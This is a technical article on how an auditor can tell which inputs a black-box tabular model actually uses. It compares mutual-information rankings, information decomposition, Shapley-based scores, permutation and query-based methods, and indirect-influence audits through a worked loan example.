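MCIR did best on a model that classifies images from 2,048 numerical features. Deleting the top 128 features by MCIR reduced accuracy from 96% to 84%, while deleting the top 128 by plain mutual information reduced it to 90%. Avoiding redundancy probably helps in such a test, because deleting a list of near-duplicates leaves many other useful features in place.

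The result was the opposite for models of household electricity demand in five areas of Norway. Each model had 28 inputs, such as the time of day, the weather and recent demand. The researchers replaced inputs with their average values, starting from the top of each ranking, and added up the loss in performance. MCIR produced the smallest total loss of the four methods in all five areas. In one area it was 2.75, compared with 3.21 for plain mutual information.

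This matters for an audit because replacing a column with its average affects a fixed model only if the model uses that column. MCIR may have ranked influential inputs too low because they had informative neighbours. For example, demand in the previous hour is probably strongly related to average demand over the previous day.

MCIR was also less consistent when the researchers recomputed the rankings from part of the data. With 20% of the rows, its top 30 inputs had an overlap score of 0.585 with the top 30 from all the rows (1 means identical lists), compared with 0.644 to 0.674 for three other methods. When the researchers counted correlated inputs as interchangeable, MCIR came first at 20% and 40% of the rows but not at 60%. The paper attributes these figures to phone sensor data in the main text and to simulated energy data in an appendix, so it is unclear which dataset they describe.

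Sengupta and colleagues claim no general superiority for MCIR. They caution that

- a score is relative to the chosen neighbourhood, and there is no single true neighbourhood to recover
- scores from different models or datasets may not be comparable, although all lie between 0 and 1
- unmeasured variables or a change in the population can alter the ranking
- the choice of estimator can change which inputs come out on top.

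An auditor who uses MCIR should therefore report U and the list of neighbours with each score. An input that scores 1 may be important or may merely have no neighbours, and U helps to tell these cases apart.

### The earlier ExCIR score cannot detect dependence

Sengupta and colleagues base their earlier method, ExCIR, on a formula that uses only means and variances. If d is the difference between the mean of an input and the mean of the output, the published formula simplifies to

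ExCIR = (d²/2) / (variance of the input + variance of the output + d²/2).

The score does not measure whether the input and the output vary together, so shuffling an input's column would not change that input's score. In the running example, every mean is zero and every input scores zero, including X1. A column of random numbers with a mean of 10 and a variance of 1 would score 0.95.

The paper nevertheless presents theorems that the score rises with correlation and, for normal variables, with mutual information. One theorem assumes that the input and output both have a mean of zero, which makes the formula zero whatever their correlation. The paper also reports a rank correlation of 0.979 between ExCIR and a standard measure of linear dependence. The formula alone cannot explain this agreement, so the experiments may have used a different calculation, or the inputs' means and variances may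 have happened to follow the same order as the linear measure.

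## How should information that several inputs share be credited?

In the running example, X2 carries 0.388 nats of information about the output, and X1 carries all of that information too. The marginal ranking gives both inputs full credit for it, while the conditional scores give credit to neither. Other methods divide the credit between the inputs or report the shared information separately. All four approaches have defenders, and an auditor needs a way to measure what two inputs share before choosing among them.

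### Splitting the information into four parts

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed partial information decomposition. It divides what two inputs jointly tell about an output into

- R, the redundant information, which either input provides
- U1 and U2, the unique information, which only X1 or only X2 provides
- S, the synergy, which appears only when both inputs are known.

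Wollstadt, Schmitt and Wibral (2021), in *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection*, set out how these parts relate to the familiar scores:

I(X1;Q) = U1 + R

I(X2;Q) = U2 + R

I(X1,X2;Q) = U1 + U2 + R + S.

Subtracting the second line from the third gives the conditional score:

I(X1;Q|X2) = U1 + S.

The marginal score includes redundancy and misses synergy, while the conditional score does the reverse. The marginal score minus the conditional score is therefore redundancy minus synergy (R − S). If an input's score falls from 0.5 to 0.2 bits when the auditor conditions on another input, the redundancy is at least 0.3 bits, and more if there is any synergy.

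Redundancy and synergy can even cancel. *Quantifying Redundant Information in Predicting a Target Random Variable* (Griffith and Ho, 2014) describes two inputs of two bits each. The first bit is the same in both inputs, and the second bits are independent. The output returns the shared bit and the exclusive-or of the two independent bits. This gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, so each input scores 1 bit whether or not the auditor knows the other. An auditor who sees no change in the score might wrongly conclude that the inputs have nothing in common.

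X1 and X2 in the running example are an easier case. Together they carry 0.549 nats, no more than X1 alone, so U2 + S is zero. If no part can be negative, U2 and S are both zero. The redundant information is then 0.388 nats, and the remaining 0.161 nats are unique to X1.

Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026) prove in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* that all decompositions without negative parts give the same answer exactly when one of two inputs carries no information about the output or adds none to what the other provides.

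### Definitions of redundancy compete

In general, the three equations cannot determine four unknowns, so somebody has to define one of the parts. If no part can be negative, the redundancy lies between

max(0, I(X1;Q) + I(X2;Q) − I(X1,X2;Q))

and the smaller of the two marginal scores. Published definitions choose different points in this range. For X1 and X3 in the running example, the formulas in Van Santen and colleagues' paper give the following values in nats.

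| Definition | Redundant | Unique to X1 | Unique to X3 | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Fi (least redundancy) | 0 | 0.549 | 0.091 | 0.255 |
| Dependency constraints | 0.059 | 0.490 | 0.032 | 0.314 |
| BROJA (most redundancy) | 0.091 | 0.458 | 0 | 0.347 |

BROJA takes its name from the initials of its five authors, who argued that unique information should give its holder an advantage in some decision. They concluded that unique information should depend only on how each input separately relates to the output. Barrett (2014), in *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing*, shows that for normal variables and a single output, every nonnegative definition with this property sets the redundancy equal to the smaller marginal score, so the correlation between the inputs has no effect on it.

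BROJA assigns X3 no unique information, even though the model uses X3 and X3 is independent of X1. An auditor who dismissed inputs without unique information would therefore dismiss one the model depends on.

Other definitions have different faults. Williams and Beer's own measure compares how much information two inputs give about each outcome, but not whether they give the same information. Griffith and Ho point out that if an output consists of two independent bits, one from each input, the measure gives 1 bit of redundancy. They also examine a measure that counts only what both inputs determine exactly, which gives zero redundancy for two flags that differ in one case out of a thousand.

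Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, review the field and call it a "multiverse" of formalisms. Some disagreement among these formalisms is unavoidable. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) identifies three properties, each extending a standard feature of information theory, that cannot all hold even for two inputs, although any two of the properties can hold together.

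The problem gets worse with more inputs. The information from three inputs must be divided into 18 parts, and the information from four into 166. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) constructs two three-input systems that have identical parts under a broad class of decompositions but different total information.

An auditor can avoid choosing a definition of redundancy by reporting the range of possible values. In the running example, the redundancy between X1 and X2 is exactly 0.388 nats, while that between X1 and X3 is between 0 and 0.091 nats.

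### Full credit for every input that carries the information

*Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (Catav, Fu and colleagues, 2021) argues that an input should not lose credit when similar inputs are added. It gives the example of a biologist who suspects that a biochemical pathway is involved in a disease and measures many molecules from it. If correlated molecules have to share credit, each added molecule lowers the scores of the others, and the pathway could look unimportant because the biologist measured so many of its molecules.

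Their score, MCI, is the most that an input can add to any set of the other inputs, including the empty set. With mutual information as the measure, it is

MCI(Xi) = max over S of I(Xi;Q|XS).

Catav and colleagues prove that MCI is the smallest score that meets two conditions. An input's score must be at least as large as the input's contribution when all the others are present, and removing another input must never raise that score. Adding an exact copy of an input leaves every existing MCI score unchanged.

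*Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* achieves a similar goal with a different method, UMFI. To score an input, UMFI transforms the other columns so that they contain no information about it but, together with that input, still contain all the table's information about the output. The score is how much the input adds to the transformed columns.

For normal variables, linear regression can remove exactly the information that the other inputs share with the one being scored. To score X2, the auditor replaces X1 with X1 − 0.9 X2 and leaves X3 unchanged. Together, X1 − 0.9 X2 and X3 carry 0.174 nats of information about the output. Adding X2 raises this to 0.896, so X2 scores 0.722.

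| Method | X1 | X2 (unused) | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal score | 0.549 | 0.388 | 0.091 |
| MCI | 0.805 | 0.522 | 0.347 |
| UMFI | 0.805 | 0.722 | 0.347 |

All three methods rank the unused X2 above X3. The unused summary X4 would also remain first under MCI, with a score of 0.808 compared with 0.805 for X1.

MCI improves on the marginal score by detecting inputs that matter only in combination. Each flag in the exclusive-or model scores 1 bit. In the suppressor model, Q = X1 − 0.9 X2 + N, X2 scores 0.240 nats under MCI and zero under UMFI. MCI serves an auditor better here because the model does use X2, although *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* criticizes MCI for crediting inputs that can be unrelated to the response. Under that paper's assumptions for normal data, UMFI is positive only for inputs statistically associated with the response.

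MCI is expensive, because the number of sets to check doubles with every added input. UMFI needs only one transformation per input.

Catav and colleagues tested MCI on 50 genes from breast cancer patients, ten of which have a known link to the disease. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, MCI's top three genes scored 1.00, against 0.77 for Shapley values and 0.30 for leaving out one gene at a time. Scoring each gene on its own also gave 1.00 for the top three, and matched MCI on the top five, ten and 50. MCI takes more work than this simpler method but did better only on the top 20, where it scored 0.88 against 0.82.

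### No credit for shared information

By contrast, a hospital deciding whether to buy a new blood test would gain nothing from it if existing tests already provide the same information, even if the new test predicts disease well by itself. Wollstadt and colleagues argue that conditional information is the right criterion for such choices because it counts an input's unique and synergistic contributions and leaves out what the chosen inputs already provide.

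For an audit, the drawback is the one from the previous section: near-copies hide each other.

### Dividing the credit

Shapley values, which come from game theory, are a way to share the proceeds of a joint effort. If the auditor learns the inputs one at a time, each input can be credited with the information it adds about the output. That credit depends on the order, so an input's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order (six in the running example).

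| Order | Credit to X1 | Credit to X2 | Credit to X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1, X2, X3 | 0.549 | 0 | 0.347 |
| X1, X3, X2 | 0.549 | 0 | 0.347 |
| X2, X1, X3 | 0.161 | 0.388 | 0.347 |
| X2, X3, X1 | 0.283 | 0.388 | 0.225 |
| X3, X1, X2 | 0.805 | 0 | 0.091 |
| X3, X2, X1 | 0.283 | 0.522 | 0.091 |
| Average | 0.438 | 0.216 | 0.241 |

Each row adds up to 0.896 nats, the total information the inputs carry about the output, and so do the averages. Unlike marginal or conditional scores, Shapley values can therefore be read as shares of that total. They also credit synergy. Each flag in the exclusive-or model gets half a bit, and the suppressor gets 0.120 nats.

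Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) argue for this approach in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*. Shapley values are the only way of allocating credit that satisfies five conditions, including that the scores add up to the total, that inputs with identical contributions get equal scores, and that an input that never contributes gets zero. They also argue that scoring inputs one at a time, or removing them one at a time, covers only the extremes of having none or all of the other inputs, whereas Shapley values account for every combination.

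The SAGE method divides a model's predictive performance, rather than mutual information, among its inputs. If the model is optimal and its errors are measured by cross-entropy, the two quantities are equal. Each input's SAGE value is then a weighted average of its conditional mutual information with the target, taken over all sets of the other inputs that could be conditioned on. SAGE normally measures performance against the true outcome, so an auditor interested in the model's behaviour should use the model's own output as the target.

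But even an unused input can contribute in this sense. X2 gets 0.216 nats, almost as much as X3, because it is informative whenever it comes before X1. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that SAGE can credit unused inputs, but say this may sometimes be desirable.

The ranking also depends on the units. If the auditor divides the variance that the inputs explain, as SAGE does with squared error, the scores are 0.595 for X1, 0.405 for X2 and 0.25 for X3, so X2 now ranks above X3 even though the model doesn't use it.

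Adding the summary X4 to the table has the same effect even in nats:

| Input | Used by the model? | Shapley value (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| X4 | No | 0.360 |
| X1 | Yes | 0.268 |
| X2 | No | 0.142 |
| X3 | Yes | 0.126 |

This is the same order as the marginal ranking, and the two unused inputs get 56% of the credit.

Adding copies of an input can also hide its importance by lowering its Shapley value, a problem that conditional scores share. If the table contains only X1 and X3, they score 0.677 and 0.219 nats. With two exact copies of X1 added, the three identical columns get 0.204 each and X3 gets 0.283, so X3 ranks first. Catav and colleagues give a similar example in which adding three copies of an input lowers its Shapley value from 0.65 to 0.15, below the values of two inputs it used to outrank.

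Covert and colleagues' practical algorithm ignores correlations between inputs when it fills in the missing ones. They note that this makes the scores reflect the model's mechanism more and the information in each input less. Such versions require query access, which the next section discusses.

### Reporting the shared part separately

An auditor can give each input several scores instead of one. *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (Ontivero-Ortega, Faes and colleagues, 2025) presents Hi-Fi, a method that gives each input three. Hi-Fi measures how much an input improves a prediction when added to different sets of the other inputs, and finds the smallest and largest improvements.

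- The unique part is the smallest improvement.
- The redundant part is the improvement from the input alone minus the smallest.
- The synergistic part is the largest improvement minus that from the input alone.

Measured by explained variance, the running example gives

| Input | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0 |
| X2 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| X3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

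This shows more than any single score does. X1 and X2 share much of their information about the output, X3's information is separate from theirs, and X2 provides no unique information.

If Hi-Fi measured in nats, it would also report 0.255 nats of synergy for both X1 and X3, although the model only adds them. Barrett traces this kind of synergy between independent inputs to the logarithm in the definition of information. Once the auditor knows X1, less of the output's variance remains, so the same reduction from X3 is a larger share of it and gives more information. Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues prefer explained variance partly for this reason.

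A model can use an input whose unique part is zero, just as it can use one whose conditional score is zero. Exact copies have no unique part, and neither do the flags in the exclusive-or model, because their information is all synergy.

Another option is to score correlated inputs as a group. If X1 and X2 count as a single item, the disagreement over the ranking disappears:

| Method | X1 and X2 together | X3 |
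|---|---|---|
| Marginal score | 0.549 | 0.091 |
| Conditional score | 0.805 | 0.347 |
| Shapley value | 0.677 | 0.219 |

The group ranks first under every method, and adding more copies of X1 to it would change nothing. The auditor learns that the model relies mainly on something that income and car value both reflect, but not which of the two it uses.

Someone also has to choose the groups. X4 is correlated with X1, X2 and X3, so grouping all correlated inputs would put every input in the table into one group.

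### Is it an error to credit a proxy?

Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, argue that importance can legitimately be assigned to several inputs that reflect the same underlying signal. For example, a researcher studying genes that act together may want to know which ones carry information about a cell's response, and a gene still carries that information when another gene does too. Du and colleagues consider conditional scores suitable for choosing inputs, but not for answering this question.

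One method transforms the inputs into independent variables, scores those, and passes the scores back to the original inputs. For a linear model with normal inputs, the result matches a classical way of dividing explained variance.

In the running example, the method replaces X1 and X2 with two independent variables, each resembling one of the originals as closely as possible. These account for 0.718 and 0.282 of the output's variance. Each original input takes 71.8% of the score of its own counterpart and 28.2% of the other's, so

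- X1 gets 0.718 × 0.718 + 0.282 × 0.282 = 0.595
- X2 gets 0.282 × 0.718 + 0.718 × 0.282 = 0.405.

X3 keeps its 0.25. These are the same numbers as the Shapley split of the variance, and again the unused input outranks X3.

Du and colleagues list auditing black-box models and diagnosing proxy behaviour among the uses of such scores. These uses are reasonable if the auditor wants to know which inputs are informative about the output. For instance, a regulator might worry that a lender's decisions closely track car ownership, whatever the cause. But their scores describe how the inputs relate to the outcome in the population, which Du and colleagues distinguish from what a particular fitted model does.

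Someone who asks which inputs the model uses needs a different answer. If the lender replaced every applicant's car value with the average, no output would change. A score of 0.405 for car value is therefore wrong as a measure of use, though it correctly measures something else.

An experiment by Catav and colleagues shows how much the answers to the two questions can differ. The outcome is exactly 3A + 2B + C, but the table contains only noisy versions of these quantities, with twelve of A, four of B and one of C. MCI ranks the versions of A first and the version of C last, which matches the weights. Shapley values and SAGE reverse this order, which Catav and colleagues treat as a failure.

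But the trained model's coefficients were also in the reverse order. The model had spread the weight of A over twelve columns, so each column had only a small effect. SAGE's ranking accurately reflected how the model used its inputs, while MCI's reflected how those inputs relate to the outcome in the world. Catav and colleagues themselves say that when a model uses only one of two duplicates, an explanation of that model should reflect this.

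An auditor who credits a proxy makes an error if the report presents the proxy's mutual information score as evidence that the model uses the proxy. Describing the score as a measure of association avoids this error, but does not show whether the model uses the proxy.

### A simulation with four definitions of importance

In November 2026, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, compared how well different prediction methods recover the importance of inputs. They separate four definitions, based on how much an input reduces the error of the best possible prediction:

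- structural importance, which records only whether the best prediction depends on the input
- marginal importance, the improvement from the input alone
- conditional importance, the improvement when all the other inputs are already available
- Shapley importance, the average improvement over all orders.

A small example shows how much these can differ. The outcome is Z × W plus noise, where Z and W are independent standard normal variables. A third input, V, is a proxy for Z and does not affect the outcome. If V has a correlation of 0.9 with Z, the formulas give

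| Definition | Z | W | V (proxy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Yes | Yes | No |
| Marginal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.19 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley | 0.230 | 0.635 | 0.135 |

The proxy gets Shapley credit because it helps predict the outcome for someone who knows W but not Z. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen write that this "is not an error", since the definition is meant to distribute shared information.

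The marginal scores are zero because they are based on squared error. Each of the three inputs gives information about the spread of the outcome but not about its average. Ranking by mutual information would therefore detect all three, but it would not show which one has no effect.

The main study covers 48 scenarios, with 10 or 50 inputs, 200 or 1,000 rows of training data, and correlations of 0, 0.5 or 0.9 within pairs of related inputs. Some inputs affect the outcome, some are proxies and 60% are irrelevant. The researchers ran each scenario 50 times with two tabular foundation models, which are pretrained and make predictions from a table of examples without further training. They compared these with three kinds of boosted trees and a linear method.

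They estimated marginal importance with models trained on one input, conditional importance by retraining without each input, and Shapley importance with SAGE. The table gives average results for one type of nonlinear outcome. Top-input recovery is the share of the truly important inputs that appear at the top of the estimated ranking. Rank correlation is 1 when the estimated order is perfect.

| Definition | Measure | Foundation models | Boosted trees |
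|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Top-input recovery | 0.91–0.94 | 0.77–0.85 |
| Conditional | Rank correlation | 0.81–0.82 | 0.74–0.78 |
| Shapley | Rank correlation | 0.80–0.81 | 0.79–0.82 |

To test the estimates of structural importance, the researchers checked whether the rankings put the inputs that affect the outcome at the top. Retraining without each input in turn found 94% to 99% of them when the outcome was linear or had a threshold, and 79% to 83% when it depended only on products of inputs. The foundation models and boosted trees had broadly similar results on this test.

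The foundation models' lead in marginal importance may be partly due to the boosted trees reusing settings chosen for the full table even when they had only one input. The researchers also tested SAGE only with 10 inputs and gave it the inputs' true distribution, which an auditor would have to estimate.

A proxy correlated with a real input counts as important under the definition of marginal importance, so a method gets credit for finding it and can score well without avoiding proxies.

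Single-input models also did well at finding the structurally important inputs, except when the outcome depended only on products. The study's design favours these one-at-a-time rankings because every term in the outcome has a weight of 1. In the linear case, a proxy's covariance with the outcome is then ρ, the correlation within its pair. A real input's covariance is at least (1 + ρ)/2, which is never less than ρ, so a proxy cannot outrank it. In the running example, X2 outranks X3 because X3 has half the weight of X1, a case the study does not test.

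Yasenov and Adams-Cohen recommend choosing the definition of importance based on the decision it will inform. Marginal importance suits screening or finding a cheap substitute for a measurement, conditional importance suits decisions about collecting more data, and Shapley importance suits dividing credit among measurements of the same thing. Of the four, structural importance comes closest to answering an auditor's question, but under it, as under the conditional scores, neither of two identical columns is important, even if the model uses one of them for every applicant.

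## Can querying the model show which redundant input it uses?

Suppose two yes/no columns, X1 and X2, are equal for every applicant. One lender's model returns X1 and another's returns X2. Both models then return the same output for every applicant, so the two lenders' tables of inputs and outputs are identical.

Any score that an auditor computes from recorded data alone will be the same for both lenders, because their tables are identical. A method that names X1 as the used input is therefore right about the first lender and wrong about the second. Adding rows would not help, because the new rows would match too.

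When two columns are near-copies, the rows where they differ can provide some evidence of which one the model uses, but such rows may be scarce. If the columns differ for one applicant in a thousand, a table of 1,000 applicants has a 37% chance of containing no rows where they differ.

An auditor with query access can submit an application in which X1 is 1 and X2 is 0. The first model returns 1 and the second returns 0. If the auditor also submits an application with the values swapped, both results together can identify two other models that fit the same table.

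| Model | X1 = 1, X2 = 0 | X1 = 0, X2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns X1 | 1 | 0 |
| Returns X2 | 0 | 1 |
| Returns 1 if both flags are 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Returns 1 if either flag is 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Randomising every input

Query access also allows a direct repair of the marginal ranking.

1. Shuffle each input column of the table separately. Every input keeps its own distribution, but the relationships between inputs disappear.
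2. Run the model on the new rows and record its outputs.
3. Score each input by its mutual information with the new outputs.

The inputs are now independent by construction, so a positive score proves that the model uses the input. In the running example, the scores become

| Input | Weight in the model | Score from recorded data (nats) | Score after randomising (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 0.549 | 0.549 |
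| X2 | 0 | 0.388 | 0 |
| X3 | 0.5 | 0.091 | 0.091 |

This is the right order. The scores of X1 and X3 would stay the same because these two inputs were already independent of each other and the model ignores X2. The score of the unused summary X4, which ranked first, would drop from 0.808 nats to zero.

Randomising the inputs also reveals the suppressor X2 in the model Q = X1 − 0.9 X2 + N. Its score rises from zero to 0.250 nats, and that of X1 rises from 0.043 to 0.332. In a model that gives X1 and X2 equal weights of 0.5, both score 0.203 nats, whereas mRMR ranked one of them below a column of random numbers.

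The ranking still fails on the exclusive-or model. The model's two flags were already independent, so each still scores zero after shuffling. Conditional scores detect both flags but need far more data. Changing one input while holding the others fixed is easier.

### Changing one input at a time

Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 for random forests, shuffles one column, reruns the model and measures how much its error rises. An auditor should measure the error against the model's original outputs, so that the score describes the model's behaviour rather than its accuracy.

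Hooker and Mentch (2019) prove in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that, for a linear model fitted by least squares, shuffling an input raises the expected squared error per row by twice the input's squared weight times its variance. In the running example, the increase is therefore 2 for X1, 0 for X2 and 0.5 for X3. In the exclusive-or model, shuffling either flag changes half of the decisions, so permutation importance detects both.

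According to *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026), permutation importance with squared error is zero exactly when the model does not depend on the input. Mutual information after randomising is also zero for an unused input, but it can be zero for a used one too. However, it needs only one set of queries for all the inputs, while permutation importance needs a new set for each. With 20 inputs and 10,000 rows, mutual information takes 10,000 queries and permutation importance takes 200,000.

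*Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) describes Quantitative Input Influence (QII), which also replaces one input with a random draw from that input's own distribution. The auditor chooses what to measure, such as one person's result, a group's approval rate or the gap between two groups. The input's influence is the difference between that measurement before and after the replacement.

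In one example, a moving company uses software to help choose whom to hire. Gender and the ability to lift heavy weights are both inputs, and both are correlated with the hiring decisions. The software approves 20% of women. If an analyst replaces every woman's gender with a random value and the rate stays at 20%, gender has no influence on that rate. If randomizing the women's lifting ability instead raises the rate, the software relies on lifting ability. The distinction matters in law because the company may be able to defend using lifting ability as a business necessity.

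Datta and colleagues also tested whether mutual information could make this distinction. They trained pairs of classifiers on census data to predict whether a person has a high income, with gender as an input to one classifier and not the other. They did the same with survey data on arrests. For logistic regression, the results were

| Data | Measure | Gender is an input | Gender is not an input |
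|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Mutual information | 0.045 | 0.043 |
| Income | QII | 0.036 | 0 |
| Arrests | Mutual information | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| Arrests | QII | 0.135 | 0 |

Removing gender from the inputs hardly changed gender's mutual information with the predictions, and in the arrests data it rose slightly. The three other types of classifier showed the same pattern. An auditor could not have told from these scores which classifiers used gender.

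Changing one input can still leave a particular person's result unchanged. If a model approves only people who are old and have a high income, it will refuse a young person with a low income even if the auditor changes one of the two inputs. For more than half of 19,537 people in the income data, no single input influenced their own result. Datta and colleagues therefore also randomise groups of inputs together, and use Shapley values to divide each group's influence among its inputs.

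### Should a new value fit the other inputs?

When an auditor replaces an applicant's income, the methods above draw the new value from the whole table. Conditional permutation draws it only from applicants who are otherwise similar, using the distribution of income given all the other inputs, which keeps the new rows realistic.

In the running example, conditional permutation scores X1 at 0.38, X2 at 0 and X3 at 0.5. X3 now ranks above X1 for the same reason it did under conditional mutual information.

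Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the auditor should ignore correlations between the inputs. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the values entered into the algorithm. Income may affect which car a person buys, but changing the income entered into the algorithm does not change the car entered. That change is an intervention on a system whose inputs cause the output and do not affect each other. The correct comparison therefore averages the output over the other inputs' usual joint distribution, without adjusting that distribution to fit the new value.

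Their simplest example has two identical flags and a model that returns the first. For a person with both flags, the output is 1, half a point above the average. Shapley values computed with conditional draws credit each flag with a quarter of a point. With unconditional draws, the first flag gets the full half point and the unused copy gets nothing.

Janzing and colleagues also ran simulations with linear models, in which unconditional draws gave much smaller errors than conditional ones. This adds little support for unconditional draws, because the researchers defined the correct credit as an input's weight times its distance from its average, which is what unconditional Shapley values give for any linear model. The case for unconditional draws therefore rests on the argument from intervention, which is sufficient for the question of what a model uses.

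### Queries about applicants who could not exist

Hooker and Mentch object that shuffling tests a model on inputs unlike anything in its training data. If the data has columns for gender and pregnancy, shuffling one of them produces records of pregnant men as often as records of pregnant women.

Such rows can be common. In the running example, X2 lies within 1.31 of 0.9 X1 for 99.7% of real applicants. After the auditor randomises the inputs, about a third of the rows fall outside that range.

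A linear model applies the same formula to these rows, so its scores stay accurate. More flexible models may be less predictable. Hooker and Mentch simulated a response that is a weighted sum of ten inputs, two of which had a correlation of 0.9. Linear regression ranked the inputs correctly, but random forests and neural networks ranked the two correlated inputs above three others with the same weight, and often above one with a larger weight.

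A smaller simulation shows why. The response depends only on x1, but a second input, x2, has a correlation of 0.9 with x1. Where there is data, a random forest's predictions depend almost entirely on x1. Almost no training rows have a high x1 and a low x2, so each tree's prediction for such inputs depends on which training rows its splits happen to group with them. These predictions vary with x2 as well, and shuffling x2 creates such inputs, so x2 gets a positive score.

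An auditor can reply that this forest does depend on x2, because its output changes with x2. Hooker and Mentch judge the scores against the formula that generated the data, while an audit concerns the fitted model. Their objection still matters for the size of a score, which may come mostly from applications that nobody would submit.

Two recommended methods are conditional permutation and retraining the model after removing or shuffling an input. An outside auditor usually cannot retrain a lender's model, and a retrained model may use different inputs from the original. Conditional permutation cannot show which of two identical inputs the model uses, because every realistic row has the same value in both columns. Telling them apart requires an unrealistic query in which the two values differ.

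### Recent evidence on unrealistic queries

Borgonovo and colleagues show how bad the problem can get, using a regression fitted to Boston house values that included products of pairs of inputs. Ordinary shuffling gave a zoning variable a score of about 220, although the variance of the house values was 84. When they restricted the shuffling to realistic rows, the score dropped to 0.72. Shapley calculations for the same regression included a prediction of −1,000 for a house worth 8.8, when the average house value was 22.5.

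The drop from 220 to 0.72 overstates the harm, because restricted shuffling lowers the scores of correlated inputs even when no model is extrapolating. Borgonovo and colleagues also calculated scores directly from the true formula in Hooker and Mentch's simulation. Raising the correlation between two inputs from 0 to 0.9 cut their scores from 0.167 to 0.033, below the 0.044 of an input with half their weight. The prediction of −1,000 is better evidence of extrapolation. The problem was much smaller for a random forest fitted to the same houses.

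*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) points out that if a model uses two correlated inputs, their permutation scores need not fall as the correlation approaches 1. The paper treats this as a violation of one of its requirements for explanations, but it is an advantage for an auditor who wants to know which inputs the model uses. If a model gives X1 and X2 weights of 0.5 each, both have a permutation score of 0.5 at any correlation. Their conditional scores fall to 0.095 at a correlation of 0.9 and to 0 for exact copies.

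The choice between the two kinds of draw affects rankings in practice. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) compared them on several datasets and found that the correlation between the two rankings ranged from about 0.47 on California house prices to 0.82 on insurance data. The largest changes involved strongly correlated inputs, such as latitude and longitude. In a simulation with correlated inputs, unconditional draws were better at recovering the pair of inputs that mattered. The paper uses unconditional draws by default and recommends reporting both when inputs are strongly correlated.

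A compromise is to change an input only slightly. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, add up the effects of many small steps, each close to real data. They consider underrating correlated inputs as serious a fault as extrapolation, and designed their score to avoid both. When an input has a separate term in the model, its score is the variance of that term, so the scores in the running example are 1, 0 and 0.25. Their rankings were similar to those from ordinary shuffling when correlations were mild, and more reliable when correlations were strong and the model extrapolated badly. But a yes/no flag can't be changed in small steps, so an auditor still needs an unrealistic query to separate two identical flags.

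*TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) tests for extrapolation by measuring how far each shuffled row lies from the training rows that determine a random forest's prediction for it. It compares this distance with the distance after shuffling a column of random numbers added before training. The test flagged strongly correlated inputs in small simulations but weakened as the number of inputs grew toward 250. An outside auditor could not run it on a black box, because it requires access to the forest's internals and control over its training. The auditor can still report what share of the queries have no similar row in the recorded table.

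Some combinations of input values are impossible by definition. If gender takes up two columns, one for male and one for female, shuffling one column produces people who belong to both categories or neither. The auditor should change the two columns together, as one input. Salary, other income and total income raise a similar problem. If the lender's system rejects applications whose figures do not add up, no query can distinguish a model that reads the total from one that adds the two parts, because both treat every valid application identically.

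### Discrimination without reading gender

A lender can discriminate without using a protected characteristic directly. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of redlining, in which a lender excludes race from a housing loan decision but uses the applicant's postal code. Where neighbourhoods are segregated, the postal code largely reveals race. An auditor who randomises the race column finds no effect, because the postal codes stay the same.

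Mutual information computed from the recorded table is then the relevant measure. In the loan example, if X2 records membership of a protected group, its score of 0.531 bits reflects the gap in approval rates. After randomising, the score falls to zero, which correctly shows that the model does not use X2, but the score no longer reflects that gap. In Datta and colleagues' tests on real data, the predictions of classifiers without gender as an input were likewise still related to gender.

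Adler and colleagues measure indirect influence by removing information about an input from every other column. To remove gender from income, for example, they take a woman at the 70th percentile of women's incomes and a man at the 70th percentile of men's incomes, and assign both the value halfway between their incomes. Income then no longer reveals gender, but people keep their rank within their own group. The auditor runs the unchanged model on the altered table and measures how much its accuracy falls, or how many of its outputs change.

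In the loan example, 90% of one group and 10% of the other have the income flag. The procedure moves both shares to 50%, which changes the flag, and therefore the decision, for 40% of applicants.

Adler and colleagues compared their audit with an earlier one that randomises inputs. The data had three columns with the same information. A was the row number, B was twice A, and C was minus A. A decision tree used only A. The table gives the share of the tree's decisions that stayed the same.

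| Column | Randomising audit | Indirect audit |
|---|---|---|
| A (used) | 50% | 50% |
| B | 100% | 53% |
| C | 100% | 53% |
| Random numbers | 100% | 96% |
| Constant | 100% | 100% |

The randomising audit picks out the one column the tree uses. The indirect audit gives all three columns about the same influence, much as the marginal ranking would. Like FairML's projection, it scores a column that the model might not use by changing the columns that the model does use.

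The procedure alters the other columns one at a time, so Adler and colleagues cannot guarantee that it removes all the information about gender. Two altered columns could still reveal gender in combination.

### Which input carries the disparity?

An auditor can use QII to find which inputs produce a disparity by measuring how randomising each input changes the gap between the groups' approval rates. In the loan example, the gap is 80 percentage points. Randomising the income flag gives both groups an approval rate of 50%, which removes the gap. Randomising the group column leaves the gap at 80 points, so income produces the whole disparity. In Datta and colleagues' income data, marital status had more influence than sex on the gap between men and women.

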